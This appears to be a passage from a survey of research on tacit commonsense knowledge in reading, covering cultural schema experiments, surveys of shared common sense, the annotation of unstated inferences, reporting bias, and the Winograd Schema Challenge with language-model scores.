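Most of these experiments tested university students who presumably read well. Urrutia, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates in the time course of inferences*, recorded the brain responses of Chilean students taking a course to improve their reading comprehension, and analysed the results for 58 of them. In a familiar story, a student opens a book to prepare for an exam and three hours later is sure he knows the material. In a less familiar one, a police officer picks up a photograph of a thief and soon feels able to recognise him in the street. The study compared these with neutral stories, such as one about children arriving for their first day at school.

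The last word of the second sentence produced a larger negative response in the familiar stories, although familiar events might have been expected to make the words easier to process and the N400 smaller. Urrutia and colleagues interpret this to mean that weaker readers work from the individual words upwards and have trouble finding their meanings. If so, readers need to be able to use their ordinary knowledge about exams while they process the words.

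The study only weakly supports that conclusion. It had no comparison group of skilled readers, so it can't show that poor reading skill caused the pattern. Its stories also ended in different words, whereas Kuperberg and colleagues compared the same word in each version.

### What this means for scripts

None of these experiments tested whether people follow a restaurant script, but they suggest that readers usually infer much less than Schank and Abelson's program SAM, which filled in the missing steps of a restaurant visit, down to the waiter who carried the lasagna to the table. People who read this way would make many inferences that neither coherence nor their goals required. Readers in Bower and colleagues' study also did not slow down more when a story skipped two steps of a routine than when it skipped one.

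A script makes its steps easily available to readers without making them go through each one. Someone who reads that John ate his lasagna and that the bill was enormous can connect the two sentences quickly because she knows that restaurants charge for food. She doesn't need to think about the waiter unless a later sentence mentions him. This agrees with the Partial Copy model, in which readers store the stated steps and consult the general script when they need it.

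The speed of some of these connections also supports the claim that such knowledge is tacit. Readers make them within a fraction of a second, too quickly to put them into words, though people told to look for an inconsistency may reason deliberately.

A writer may leave a step out of a restaurant story because readers will infer it, as with the bill, or because the story makes sense without it, as with the waiter's walk to the table. Readers need to infer only the bill, so counting every missing step in the script would overstate how much they infer.

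## Surveys, cultural comparisons and annotated texts: how much is shared and how much unstated

Most people in the reading-time experiments were university students, and the students in any one experiment had probably had similar experiences. To find out how widely people share everyday knowledge, researchers have to compare people who differ. Some have given the same text to readers from different backgrounds, and others have asked large numbers of people which everyday claims they accept. To find out how much goes unstated, researchers have annotated published texts with the information a reader has to add.

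### Wrestlers and prisoners

In 1977, Richard Anderson, Ralph Reynolds and two colleagues asked students to read two passages, each with two possible meanings. One could describe a wrestling match or a prison break, since wrestlers and prisoners both try to escape. The other could describe an evening of cards or a woodwind quartet playing. *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981) reports that men studying physical education usually took the passages to be about wrestling and cards, while women studying music education usually took them to be about a prison break and a quartet. These interpretations were evident in their multiple-choice answers and in the details they added when recalling the passages.

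Most of the students settled on one meaning and said they had not noticed another while reading. This supports the claim that commonsense knowledge is tacit, because a student who never notices a choice can't have knowingly used her knowledge of prisons to make it. When other researchers repeated the experiment, though, a larger proportion of readers said they had noticed a second meaning.

The results are weaker evidence about whether the knowledge is shared. Music students know that prisoners sometimes escape, and athletes know that musicians play together, so both groups could presumably have understood either version. They differed in which knowledge came to mind first. A writer who relies on readers to fill a gap therefore needs them to have the right knowledge and to think of it at the right moment.

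The same person can also bring different knowledge to one text. In experiments by Anderson and James Pichert, people read about two boys skipping school at one boy's home while imagining themselves as either a burglar or a home buyer. After recalling the story once, some of them switched roles and tried again. Between 65 and just over 80 per cent of those who switched then remembered at least one new detail that suited the new role. For example, new burglars remembered that the side door was always unlocked, and new buyers that the roof leaked. Anderson, Pichert and Shirey (1979), in *Effects of the Reader's Schema at Different Points in Time*, found that switching roles helped about as much two weeks later. Nearly every adult knows what burglars and buyers look for, so people with the same knowledge can still take different things from a story.

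It is hard to tell why the wrestling passage divided the students. All the musicians were women and all the athletes were men, and a later study found that both a reader's sex and a reader's subject were related to the interpretation. The students also read the passages in their own classes, as Pearson, Hansen and Gordon (1979) point out in *The Effect of Background Knowledge on Young Children's Comprehension*. Sitting in a physical education class brings wrestling to mind even without long experience of it. Another follow-up study found that the setting did affect the interpretation.

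### Weddings and insults

Readers from different countries are more likely to differ in what they know. In 1979, Margaret Steffensen, Chitra Joag-dev and Anderson gave Indian and American readers a letter about a typical Indian wedding and another about a typical American one. Both groups read the letter about their own country's wedding faster and remembered more of it. They also added details to that letter that suited the culture, and distorted the other letter to fit what they knew.

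Bartlett gave his British readers only an unfamiliar Native American story, which might have been difficult for any reader. Steffensen and colleagues avoided this problem by using two letters, one about each group's culture, and having both groups read both. If the Indian letter had been harder in itself, both groups would have done worse on it, but each group did better on the letter about its own culture. Readers also remembered more of the points that other people from their own culture had rated as important, whichever letter they were recalling.

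These results suggest that people share much more commonsense knowledge about weddings within a culture than across cultures. Because the comparison is between group averages, it doesn't show how much two people from the same culture share.

Reynolds and colleagues wondered whether the same thing happens within one country, where children watch the same television programmes. They wrote a letter in which a boy tells a friend about his day at school, including an incident in the lunch queue. In the later version of the letter, Bubba tells the narrator he was so ugly at birth that the doctor slapped his face. The narrator replies that Bubba was so ugly that the doctor slapped his mother instead. Everyone laughs, more boys join in, and a teacher comes over to quieten them.

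The letter describes sounding, a game of ritual insults played mostly by Black adolescent boys in front of an audience that judges them, but does not explain the game. In the first experiment, 186 eighth-grade students (usually aged 13 or 14) summarised an earlier version of the letter. In the second, the researchers asked 105 students to recall as much as possible and excluded nine who had not taken the task seriously. Two judges then decided whether each student had described a fight or a verbal game.

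| Readers | Described a fight | Described a verbal game | Unclear or something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Black students | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| First experiment, white students | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| Second experiment, Black students | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Second experiment, white students | 22% | 10% | 68% |

The first version included phrases such as "knocked down" and a racial slur, which led students of both groups to think of a violent racial confrontation. For the second experiment, the researchers removed these phrases. They also removed names for the game, since any difference between the groups might otherwise have reflected only vocabulary. In the first experiment, one white boy misunderstood "the dozens", another name for the game, and wrote that fists were "flying by the dozens".

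About two-thirds of the students in the second experiment wrote recalls that could fit either interpretation, so the recalls alone are limited evidence. The students also rated sentences, none of which had appeared in the letter, from 1 (in the letter, in the same words) to 4 (neither stated nor implied). Black students gave an average of 2.2 to sentences that fitted a game and 3.0 to sentences that fitted a fight, while white students gave 2.8 and 2.2. When asked why the onlookers laughed, 43 per cent of the white students said it was because of a fight, compared with 15 per cent of the Black students.

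The students filled in other gaps differently too. The narrator writes that he "got it" when he got home, without saying what happened. A number of Black students recalled a whipping, while white students wrote about scoldings. Readers seem to have supplied the punishment from experience in their own families.

In the second experiment, the Black students lived in Memphis and the white students in rural Illinois, so the difference could have come from living in a city or in the South. The first experiment makes this less likely, because white students from inner-city Chicago rated the sentences much as those from a small Illinois town did. The game is played mainly by boys, and the difference was clearer when the researchers looked only at the boys.

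Reynolds and colleagues chose the game because they expected it to divide readers, so their results don't show how often ordinary texts do. They thought that publishers tried to avoid such material, but that nobody had good evidence of how much remained. A study of one school reading test gives some idea. Researchers searched the answers of 30,000 Black and white children for questions on which children with the same overall score did better or worse depending on their race. By a strict standard, they found two questions consistently biased against Black children in the fifth and sixth grades and one biased in their favour.

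Such assumptions are also hard to spot. Another group had checked the same test for cultural bias and picked out five questions. All five turned out to be somewhat biased, but the group had missed the two most biased ones. One of these two concerned a passage in which Captain Cook names some islands the Friendly Islands because of "the character of their people". Most white children chose "nature" as the meaning of "character", the answer the test counted as correct, but many Black children chose "style". Reynolds and colleagues argued that "style" was not wrong. The test's writers had relied on how their own community used the word without realising that other communities might use it differently.

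A Black boy in the lunch-queue study had the same difficulty in reverse. When he heard that white children thought the letter was about a fight, he asked, "What's the matter? Can't they read?"

### Asking two thousand people

Each of these comparisons tests one topic, whereas a survey can test thousands of claims at once. To measure how far people agree about what is common sense, Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, collected 4,407 short claims and recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, describe the data in detail. All participants were English-speaking residents of the United States, with an average age of 44. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen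 claims, so each claim had about 23 raters.

For each claim, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The second question tests for common ground, since knowledge that everyone has but nobody expects others to have would be of little use in conversation.

Whiting and Watts called their measure commonsensicality. For a single claim, it combines two figures:

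- consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|
- awareness = share who correctly predict what the majority thinks
- commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Of the 22 people who rated the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed, for a consensus of 0.73, and 21 correctly expected most people to agree, for an awareness of 0.95. The claim's score is the square root of the product of the two, or 0.83. The claim "Eighty percent of success is showing up" had a consensus of 0.14, because 12 of its 21 raters agreed. It would have scored only 0.38 even if every rater had predicted the majority correctly.

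To measure how many claims a whole group has in common, Whiting and Watts also defined pq common sense as the share q of claims that a share p of the population all hold. *Common sense is not actually very common*, a news article about the survey, reports that about 44 per cent of the claims were rated as commonsensical by at least 75 per cent of people. When everyone had to agree, the figure fell to 6.6 per cent. Whiting concluded that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own", in a Penn Today article republished by Knowledge at Wharton.

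Unanimity is a very demanding standard, so these figures are weaker evidence against shared commonsense knowledge than they seem. If 95 per cent of adults agree with a claim, the chance that 23 randomly chosen people will all agree with it is only about 31 per cent, and a single careless click can break the agreement. Larger groups unsurprisingly had fewer beliefs in common, since adding a person to a group can never increase the number of claims that all its members accept. The important result is how fast that number falls, which depends on predicted answers. Each person rated 50 of the 4,407 claims, about 1 per cent. To work out which groups of people shared which claims, the researchers trained a model to predict the other 99 per cent of the answers, as CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a page from their own laboratory, explains.

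Nguyen and colleagues report a measure that does not rely on predicted answers. They repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and scored every claim separately in each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.60, which they took as evidence that people differ greatly in what they consider common sense. But each half had only about a dozen raters per claim, so the scores would have varied a good deal by chance even if both halves had held the same beliefs.

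A person's idea of common sense can also be unique even if it overlaps almost entirely with other people's. Two people who agree on 4,400 of the 4,407 claims, for example, still differ on seven. A speaker can leave out a fact that a remark depends on as long as the listener knows it, even if the two disagree about other claims.

### Are these the claims that scripts contain?

The claims came from seven sources. Two were collections of commonsense statements built for artificial intelligence, ConceptNet with 581 claims and ATOMIC with 697. People online supplied others by completing short sentences (630) or responding to a given subject (832). The remaining 38 per cent came from books of aphorisms (709), emails from American political campaigns (668) and news reports (290).

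Some of the claims would fit easily into a script or a frame, such as that the last thing people do when they take a shower is dry off, or that a shirt is likely to be in a closet. Others are very different, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love" or a saying about justice and force. Schank never supposed that a reader must accept a proverb about justice to follow a restaurant story. Raters classified 2,805 of the claims as opinions and 1,602 as facts, so the average result reflects opinions more than the knowledge that Schank, Minsky and Hobbs described.

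As the view would predict, people agreed more about the plainer claims. Facts scored on average 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale, and claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about social life. "Triangles have three sides" was among the claims most likely to count as common sense. Still, the gap between facts and opinions is smaller than we would expect if everyone shared everyday facts but not opinions.

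Part of the reason may be that agreeing with a sentence is different from using the knowledge behind it. Someone may reject the claim about the shower because he dries himself after getting out, or because he combs his hair last. He would still understand a story in which a woman turns off the water and reaches for a towel. Scripts and frames allow for such exceptions, but people taking a survey have to accept or reject a general statement, and those who think of exceptions may reject it.

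A survey can also miss knowledge that nobody thought to write down, such as the custom of Japanese diners taking off their shoes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that volunteers who supply commonsense facts tend to offer those that stand out to them rather than those that matter most for reasoning. The most widely shared facts may therefore be the least likely to appear in a survey's list of claims.

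The raters' age, sex, income and politics had little effect on what they counted as common sense. This need not conflict with the cultural comparisons that used wedding letters and the lunch-queue game, because the survey did not ask about such things in the same way and all its raters lived in one country. Whiting and Watts hope to extend the work to other cultures. For now, the survey is a guide to how far American adults agree on a particular mixture of facts, proverbs and opinions. Bower and colleagues' students, who listed restaurant actions themselves, gave better evidence about scripts but were a far narrower group.

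### What readers add to a text

If a text depends on unstated knowledge, readers who lack that knowledge should understand it less well. Pearson and colleagues tested this with 25 children aged seven and eight, who first answered eight questions about spiders. They picked the ten who knew most and the ten who knew least, two groups similar in reading ability and measured intelligence. A week later, these children read a story about spiders and answered twelve questions. The story stated the answers to six of them, and the other six required children to add something they already knew.

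Children who knew more about spiders answered 7.5 questions correctly on average, and the others answered 4.8. The difference was reliable for questions about unstated information but not for questions about stated information. However, the sizes of these two differences were not reliably different from each other, so the experiment doesn't prove that knowledge helps more when a text leaves something out.

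In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same questions but changed the story. Their example is a story in which John bakes a cake for Mary. One version says he did so because it was her birthday, the other gives no reason, and both groups are asked why he baked it. The children gave about a fifth fewer correct answers when such information was removed. Even common knowledge, such as that a cake may be for a birthday, doesn't entirely make up for a missing statement.

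Knowledge about spiders is less common than knowledge about birthdays, and these experiments don't show how much unstated knowledge an ordinary text requires. To find out, someone has to go through real texts and list it. Peter LoBue and Alexander Yates did this in 2011 with material from a test in which a computer program reads a short text and decides whether a second statement follows from it. They picked out 108 items that required commonsense reasoning, and one of the two researchers spent more than three months writing out, step by step, how each conclusion followed.

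The steps relied on 221 pieces of background knowledge, or about two for each conclusion. LoBue and Yates sorted these into 20 categories, including cause and effect, preconditions, parts of things, geography and arithmetic, and only six didn't fit any of them. They then trained non-experts to do the sorting, and the non-experts' agreement was 0.678 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's.

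That is good agreement for such a difficult task, but the helpers were only classifying pieces of knowledge that one researcher had already written down. Another researcher might have found that the same conclusion needed four pieces of knowledge or only one, and the figure doesn't measure this.

The test also determined which conclusions LoBue and Yates studied. One of its texts was a news story about Nadya Suleman, a mother of octuplets who dismissed nurses working for her free of charge because she thought they were spying on her. The conclusion attached to it was that she had 14 children, since the story mentions six others, but a reader who inferred only that would have missed most of the story.

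### The theft that nobody mentions

Davis (2014) started from the texts instead. In *Toward Annotating Commonsense Inferences in Text*, he tried to list all the commonsense inferences that a reader needs for a few short news stories. He imagined a program with a complete dictionary and a perfect grasp of grammar and meaning, but no understanding of the world or of why people communicate, and asked what else it would need. He admitted that knowledge of language and knowledge of the world can't really be separated this sharply.

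His main example is a paragraph about the Mona Lisa. On a late summer morning in Paris in 1911, "the impossible happened" and the painting "vanished". It had been in its usual place in the Louvre on Sunday evening, but it was gone when the museum reopened on Tuesday. Someone found the empty frame behind a radiator, a newspaper printed an extra edition, and reporters rushed to the museum, where the acting director and his curators were speculating to the press.

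Davis found 34 inferences in these seven sentences, and 12 concern the theft, the thief, and the thief's actions and motives, although the paragraph never states that anyone stole the painting.

One inference is that "vanished" is a figure of speech. A reader with the background knowledge that physical objects hardly ever literally vanish concludes that the painting was unexpectedly missing from its place. Davis wrote a multiple-choice question for each inference, and here the wrong answer is that the painting became invisible.

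To connect the first two sentences, readers must also infer that the painting's disappearance is the impossible event, and not something that happened afterwards. To see why it would be called impossible, they need to know that people take great care to keep valuable objects where they belong, that a museum painting is valuable, and that the museum's administrators are responsible for it. Davis tested the importance of this knowledge by changing the object. If the story said that the impossible had happened and a bar of soap had vanished from the men's bathroom at the Louvre, readers would take it as a joke. The grammar is the same, so the difference must come from what readers know about soap and paintings.

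Davis also listed the inference that the museum's administration had not removed the painting. Once readers rule out the people entitled to move it, they can infer from the abandoned frame and the excited press that someone almost certainly stole it. Grice would have expected the writer to leave this out, since any reader can supply it.

Davis's count suggests that writers of some news stories leave much knowledge unstated, relying on about five such inferences in every sentence. But he had serious doubts about counting them. He wrote that "no aspect is tightly defined" in the project, including what an inference is and how to tell one from two. He also called his division of background knowledge into separate facts somewhat arbitrary. For example, he lists the knowledge about museums as three facts, but another analyst could easily split the first into two, because it states both that people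 guard valuable objects and that such objects are therefore unlikely to go missing.

Some of the background knowledge was hard to state. The story calls the reporters "incredulous", but they were probably astonished that the painting was missing rather than doubtful that it was. To explain how readers know this, Davis wrote that an art theft is not so surprising that a reporter with a reasonable source would seriously doubt it. This knowledge seemed "awfully specialized" to him.

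Davis did not ask several people to annotate the same text, because he expected them to agree too little for a measure of agreement to be useful. They might have agreed more on a narrower question. LoBue and Yates found respectable agreement when they asked people to classify existing statements, as did Mulkar-Mehta and colleagues when they asked which of two descriptions was more detailed. Davis expected people to disagree at an earlier step, when deciding what the inferences are.

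Davis's lists are also incomplete. They leave out general rules about what stays the same when something happens, such as that the wall remains when the painting goes. A program would need these rules constantly, but no one would think of listing them for every sentence. Including them would raise the count, though a stricter idea of what readers need would lower it. Davis recognised that readers could make endless inferences and tried to include only the important ones, but he often had little justification for his choices beyond their obvious importance. He also did not measure whether readers actually make these inferences, and McKoon and Ratcliff would expect ordinary readers to skip many of the 34.

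The choice of text also affects the count. Davis picked stories that presented interesting problems, and found that unusual stories needed more inferences than routine reports of bombings and tornadoes. He gave up on passages from a biology textbook because he couldn't break the knowledge they required into separate pieces. For one passage, a reader seemed to need so much background that Davis wasn't sure what the text added. Geography made up 16.5 per cent of the knowledge in LoBue and Yates's collection, but Davis's contained only one inference about geography and none about arithmetic, while psychology and social relations played a much larger part.

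Neither project tested whether the knowledge is shared. Davis assumed that readers would make the same inferences as he did. His multiple-choice questions could check this if a varied group of adults answered them, but he reported no answers from readers. Garfinkel doubted that shared understanding could be measured. Davis's difficulties support that doubt for individual inferences, because the count depends on where the analyst divides them. Researchers could still ask people whether they think someone stole the painting.

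### Why text is a skewed record of ordinary life

Listing what a text leaves out doesn't show whether people write it down elsewhere. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme argued that a program searching other texts for the missing facts won't necessarily find the most ordinary ones most often, because how often people mention an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. They called the difference reporting bias. *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that texts may mention a person being late more often than a person arriving on time.

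Texts often omit what is usual for the reason Grice gave for omissions in conversation. People expect one another to arrive on time, so there is usually no point in saying that someone did, while lateness needs an explanation or an apology. How many times people mention an event equals the number of times it happens multiplied by the chance that they mention it when it does. If a man is on time for work on 1,900 days out of 2,000, and his colleagues mention half of his late arrivals in their messages but only one in a hundred of his punctual ones, they will write about his lateness 50 times and his punctuality 19 times. A program that counted mentions would therefore classify him as usually late.

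More text would make the count more precise but would not correct this error, because the count would still combine the two quantities and provide no way to separate them.

Reporting bias supports the claim that commonsense knowledge goes unstated, and extends it from single conversations to writing in general. But reporting bias concerns how often people mention something relative to how often it happens. People may rarely write "she arrived on time" and still do so thousands of times, so the knowledge can be underrepresented in text without being absent.

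Saba (2018), a critic of machine learning, went further and argued in *On the Winograd Schema* that no program could learn to understand ordinary language from data alone. He called the omission of shared knowledge the missing text phenomenon. In one of his examples, a waiter says "the omelet wants another beer", and the listener has to supply the person eating the omelet. In another, Dave wants to be a guitarist because he thinks "it" is a great instrument, though the sentence mentions no guitar. Saba reasoned that speakers have already removed everything the listener can supply, so ordinary language is as compressed as it can be. Mathematical results link learning from data to compressing it, and he took this to mean that language with nothing left to compress cannot be learned from data alone.

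Language models, which learn mainly from text, now interpret such sentences easily, so the argument must be wrong. The mistake is probably to assume that what a single remark leaves out is missing from all text. A waiter doesn't mention the customer because his colleague can infer who is meant, but novels, menus and advice columns mention people who order omelettes. One writer may state what another omits, or imply it by describing what happens next. Even the sentence "the room was getting too stuffy, and I opened the windows", which Bian and colleagues use to illustrate an omission, gives a reader some evidence that people need fresh air.

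Bian and colleagues tested a related idea, that people pass on everyday knowledge more through stories than through general rules. They compared three language models, all old by 2026 standards: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two smaller models, Vicuna and Alpaca. They took 100 questions from each of 28 sets of commonsense questions and had the models write either general rules or a story about a past experience related to each question. One question asked where adults use glue sticks, and the correct answer was "office". ChatGPT's rules mentioned arts and crafts, homes and classrooms first, and offices did not appear until the fourth rule. Its story was about a woman who used a glue stick at the office to put together a presentation board.

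Bian and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge whether each story and rule agreed with common sense. For Vicuna, 98.8 per cent of stories were judged to agree, against 96.2 per cent of rules, and the other two models also did better with stories. When the models answered questions using their own stories or rules, stories generally helped more with questions about daily events, and rules with questions about science. The researchers attributed this to reporting bias, because the models' training text contained many stories about daily life and few general statements about it.

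The comparison only partly supports that explanation. ChatGPT judged its own writing as well as the other models', though the researchers also had people check a small sample. Stories worked better than rules, but not always better than having neither. On one set of questions about what happens next in an everyday activity, ChatGPT answered 67.6 per cent correctly with neither and only about 61 per cent with either stories or rules. It could use its knowledge of what usually happens next without first putting that knowledge into words.

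## Testing machines on unstated knowledge

The multiple-choice questions that Bian and colleagues gave to ChatGPT continue a kind of test that began in Schank's group at Yale. Wendy Lehnert, one of Schank's students, wrote QUALM, a program described in her book *The Process of Question Answering* (1978) that answered questions about stories SAM had processed. She argued that because people can ask about any aspect of a story, answering questions is the best evidence that a person or program has understood it. Questions that the story doesn't answer are especially useful. For example, SAM supplied a missing step when it answered that John had paid his bill, although the story never mentioned payment.

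Lehnert's program QUALM had to identify what a question was asking for before it could look for an answer, and Lehnert sorted questions into thirteen kinds. One kind asks why something did not happen, such as why a customer didn't eat his hamburger. The question makes sense only because customers normally eat what they order. To answer it, a program has to know what normally happens and find the event that prevented it.

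The people who wrote Yale's programs also chose the stories, and they could add a missing fact whenever a program failed. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all early programs for working out what pronouns refer to were likewise demonstrations of an idea, and that researchers hardly ever evaluated them systematically. Such demonstrations could not show how much knowledge a program had beyond the examples its builders had in mind.

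### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of questions that a program's builders would not have seen. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Winograd's sentences about the councilmen and the demonstrators. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) presented it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. A program can do well on the Turing test by making jokes and dodging questions, and it has to give false answers to questions such as how tall it is.

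They also considered the test from which LoBue and Yates took their material, in which a program decides whether one statement follows from another. The program must give a direct answer, but people find it hard to define "follows". For example, someone who reads that the police have recovered Munch's painting *The Scream* will agree that the painting is worth more than $1,000, though nothing in the sentence guarantees it.

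A Winograd schema asks only what a pronoun refers to. Levesque and colleagues set four rules:

- The sentence mentions two parties of the same sort, such as two women, two objects or two groups.
- It contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of them.
- The question asks which of the two the pronoun refers to.
- Replacing one word, the special word, with another leaves a sensible sentence but reverses the answer.

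Their first example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what is too big. The word "in" makes the trophy the contents and the suitcase the container. A reader knows that contents fit only if they are smaller than the space inside the container, so either the contents are too big or the container is too small. Since the sentence says "big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The sentence doesn't state the rule about sizes, just as Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen doesn't state how big a box is.

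The paired sentences were meant to defeat programs that rely on word patterns. A program that always picks the first thing mentioned, for example, would be right when the answer is the trophy but wrong when it is the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any clue that is the same in both sentences will be right only half the time on average. Only the special word can help, and "big" and "small" occur in similar contexts. Levesque and colleagues therefore called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that a huge collection of text would probably not help a program unless someone had posted the answers online.

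*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) reports how Google Translate translated two English sentences into German. For "The telephone is working", it correctly chose the verb for functioning. For "The telephone on the desk is working", it wrongly chose the verb for doing a job. The program had learned which words occur close together, so three extra words were enough to cause the error.

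Two kinds of sentence fail as schemas. In the first, one word gives the answer away. In a sentence saying that women stopped taking some pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, a program can find the answer using only the fact that pills can't be pregnant. In the second, the clue is weaker. If a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, "it" could be the bus, but people associate racing cars with speed, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racing car with a delivery truck.

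The other kind of flawed schema is too ambiguous for people. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," "he" must be Bill. But with "pleased" instead of "jealous," "he" could be either man. An ordinary reader can answer a good schema immediately, without noticing that the sentence could mean anything else.

Levesque and colleagues considered this lack of awareness normal. People don't notice that they are thinking when they work out who feared violence, but "using what we know is the only explanation that makes sense" of their ability to answer. This is a plausible version of the claim that people's commonsense knowledge is tacit. The broader claim that any solver, including a machine, must use what it knows to answer turned out to be the weakest point in the case for the test.

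### How hard the pairs were to write

Davis wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. He and his colleagues had expected to produce large numbers easily, but English pronouns follow preferences that knowledge doesn't always override. Kocijan and colleagues cite the linguist Andrew Kehler's version of Winograd's sentence, in which the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the facts about councils and demonstrators haven't changed. People therefore use the form of a sentence as well as their knowledge, and a schema works only when its form allows either reading.

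The test items also needed answers that people agreed on. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) reported that 21 people answered 89 new schemas and 108 other pronoun problems, and that 91 per cent of their answers matched the intended ones. For that year's contest, they picked 60 of each for which people had very reliably given the intended answer. Because the organisers had removed the items on which people disagreed, the high agreement on contest items is weak evidence that commonsense knowledge is shared in general.

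Some answers also depend on where the reader lives. In one Winograd schema, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, and Charlie acts as if he owes Bob nothing. The reader must decide which of them "he" refers to when "he" is very hurt and when "he" is very ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues note that this schema might not work so well in a country where college is nearly free.

### From guessing to ninety per cent

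The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, in July 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. According to *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, a program had to score at least 90 per cent in two rounds and come within five points of human performance to be eligible for the $25,000 prize. Because schemas were hard to write, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published texts. In one, a program had to work out what "it" refers to when a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did".

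Four teams entered six programs, which scored between 32 and 48 per cent. Unexpected punctuation in the input had confused one team's programs, and after a correction two of them reached 58 per cent (35 of 60 problems). A program guessing at random between two candidates would do at least that well about one time in eight. No team qualified for the second round, so the organisers never used the actual schemas.

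Most of the other entrants had built the knowledge needed for the published examples into their programs, which did no better than chance on new ones. Yale's programs had faced the same problem. A program described in 2019 shows that the difficulty lay in getting the information to reason about, rather than in the reasoning itself. It solved 84 per cent of the original schemas when a person analysed the sentences and supplied the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software did this work.

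Language models succeeded without anyone writing down the facts. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had a language model compute which of the two sentences was more probable as English text. Saba argued against this method because he thought big and small trophies should appear about equally often in a large body of text. Trinh and Le's models scored 64 per cent, modest but better than guessing, and later models improved on it rapidly.

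The table gives scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected. The original set contains 273 sentences, and WinoGrande, a larger set, followed in 2019. A dash means they list no score.

| Year | Language model | Extra training on pronoun problems | Original set | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's own models | No | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% | – |
| 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% | – |
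| 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5 | Yes | – | 91.3% |

In one study, people scored 92 per cent on 143 of the original sentences. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he led the work with BERT. In 2011 the computer scientist Ed Hovy had predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge.

### Forty-four thousand more sentences

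Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built *WinoGrande* (2019) because programs scored close to humans on the original schemas but showed little common sense elsewhere. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank in place of the pronoun, and had others check that readers could fill the blanks easily.

The researchers then filtered out items whose wording gave away the answer. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and trained many very simple programs on random subsets of these lists. If more than three-quarters of the programs got an item right, its wording probably contained a clue, and the researchers could discard it. For example, advanced rock climbing is associated with being strong more often than with being weak. The filter left 12,282 items.

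But the filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. According to Kocijan and colleagues, 56 per cent of the remaining items had lost their partners. Without the partner, a clue elsewhere in the sentence can point to the right answer every time, which is what Levesque's fourth rule was meant to prevent. Some items also had obvious word associations. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. Others were hard to understand or stated their own answers.

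*WinoWhat* (2025) lists WinoGrande scores for models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 answered 87.5 per cent of the items correctly, Google's Gemma 2 83.7 per cent, and the models in Meta's Llama 2 family between 69.2 and 80.2 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. Models have improved greatly since then, but WinoGrande can't measure by how much, because once a model scores close to the human level, most of the items it still gets wrong are disputed or badly written.

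### Why a solved test settled so little

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow problem without addressing the general problem of understanding language. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the people who launched the challenge, concluded that he was right. They thought the schemas were easy for people to answer and easy to mark, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning.

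Kocijan and colleagues' main explanation is that they had confused a task with one method of doing it. People use knowledge of trophies and suitcases to find what "it" refers to, so the researchers assumed that a machine would have to use it too. The designers of the challenge had argued for this assumption because they expected word statistics to fail on the paired sentences, but Kocijan and colleagues judged their arguments not solid enough. Searle had raised a related objection to Yale's programs, that a system can give the same answers as a reader without doing what a reader does.

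The schemas also covered only part of what people know. Only one required reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, which is so important in the story of Ann, Bob and the film at the Roxy. They barely touched on crafts or farming. The pronoun always referred to something the text had named, whereas in ordinary speech people say "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where "they" means staff nobody has mentioned.

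In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, who later helped to run the contest, suggested making programs explain their answers. The organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Others later tried it with multiple-choice explanations, and as of 2022, programs that chose the right referent often could not choose the right reason. Today's chatbots readily give sensible reasons for such answers, but in programs, as in people, a good reason given afterwards does not prove that it produced the answer.

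### The impossible and the merely improbable

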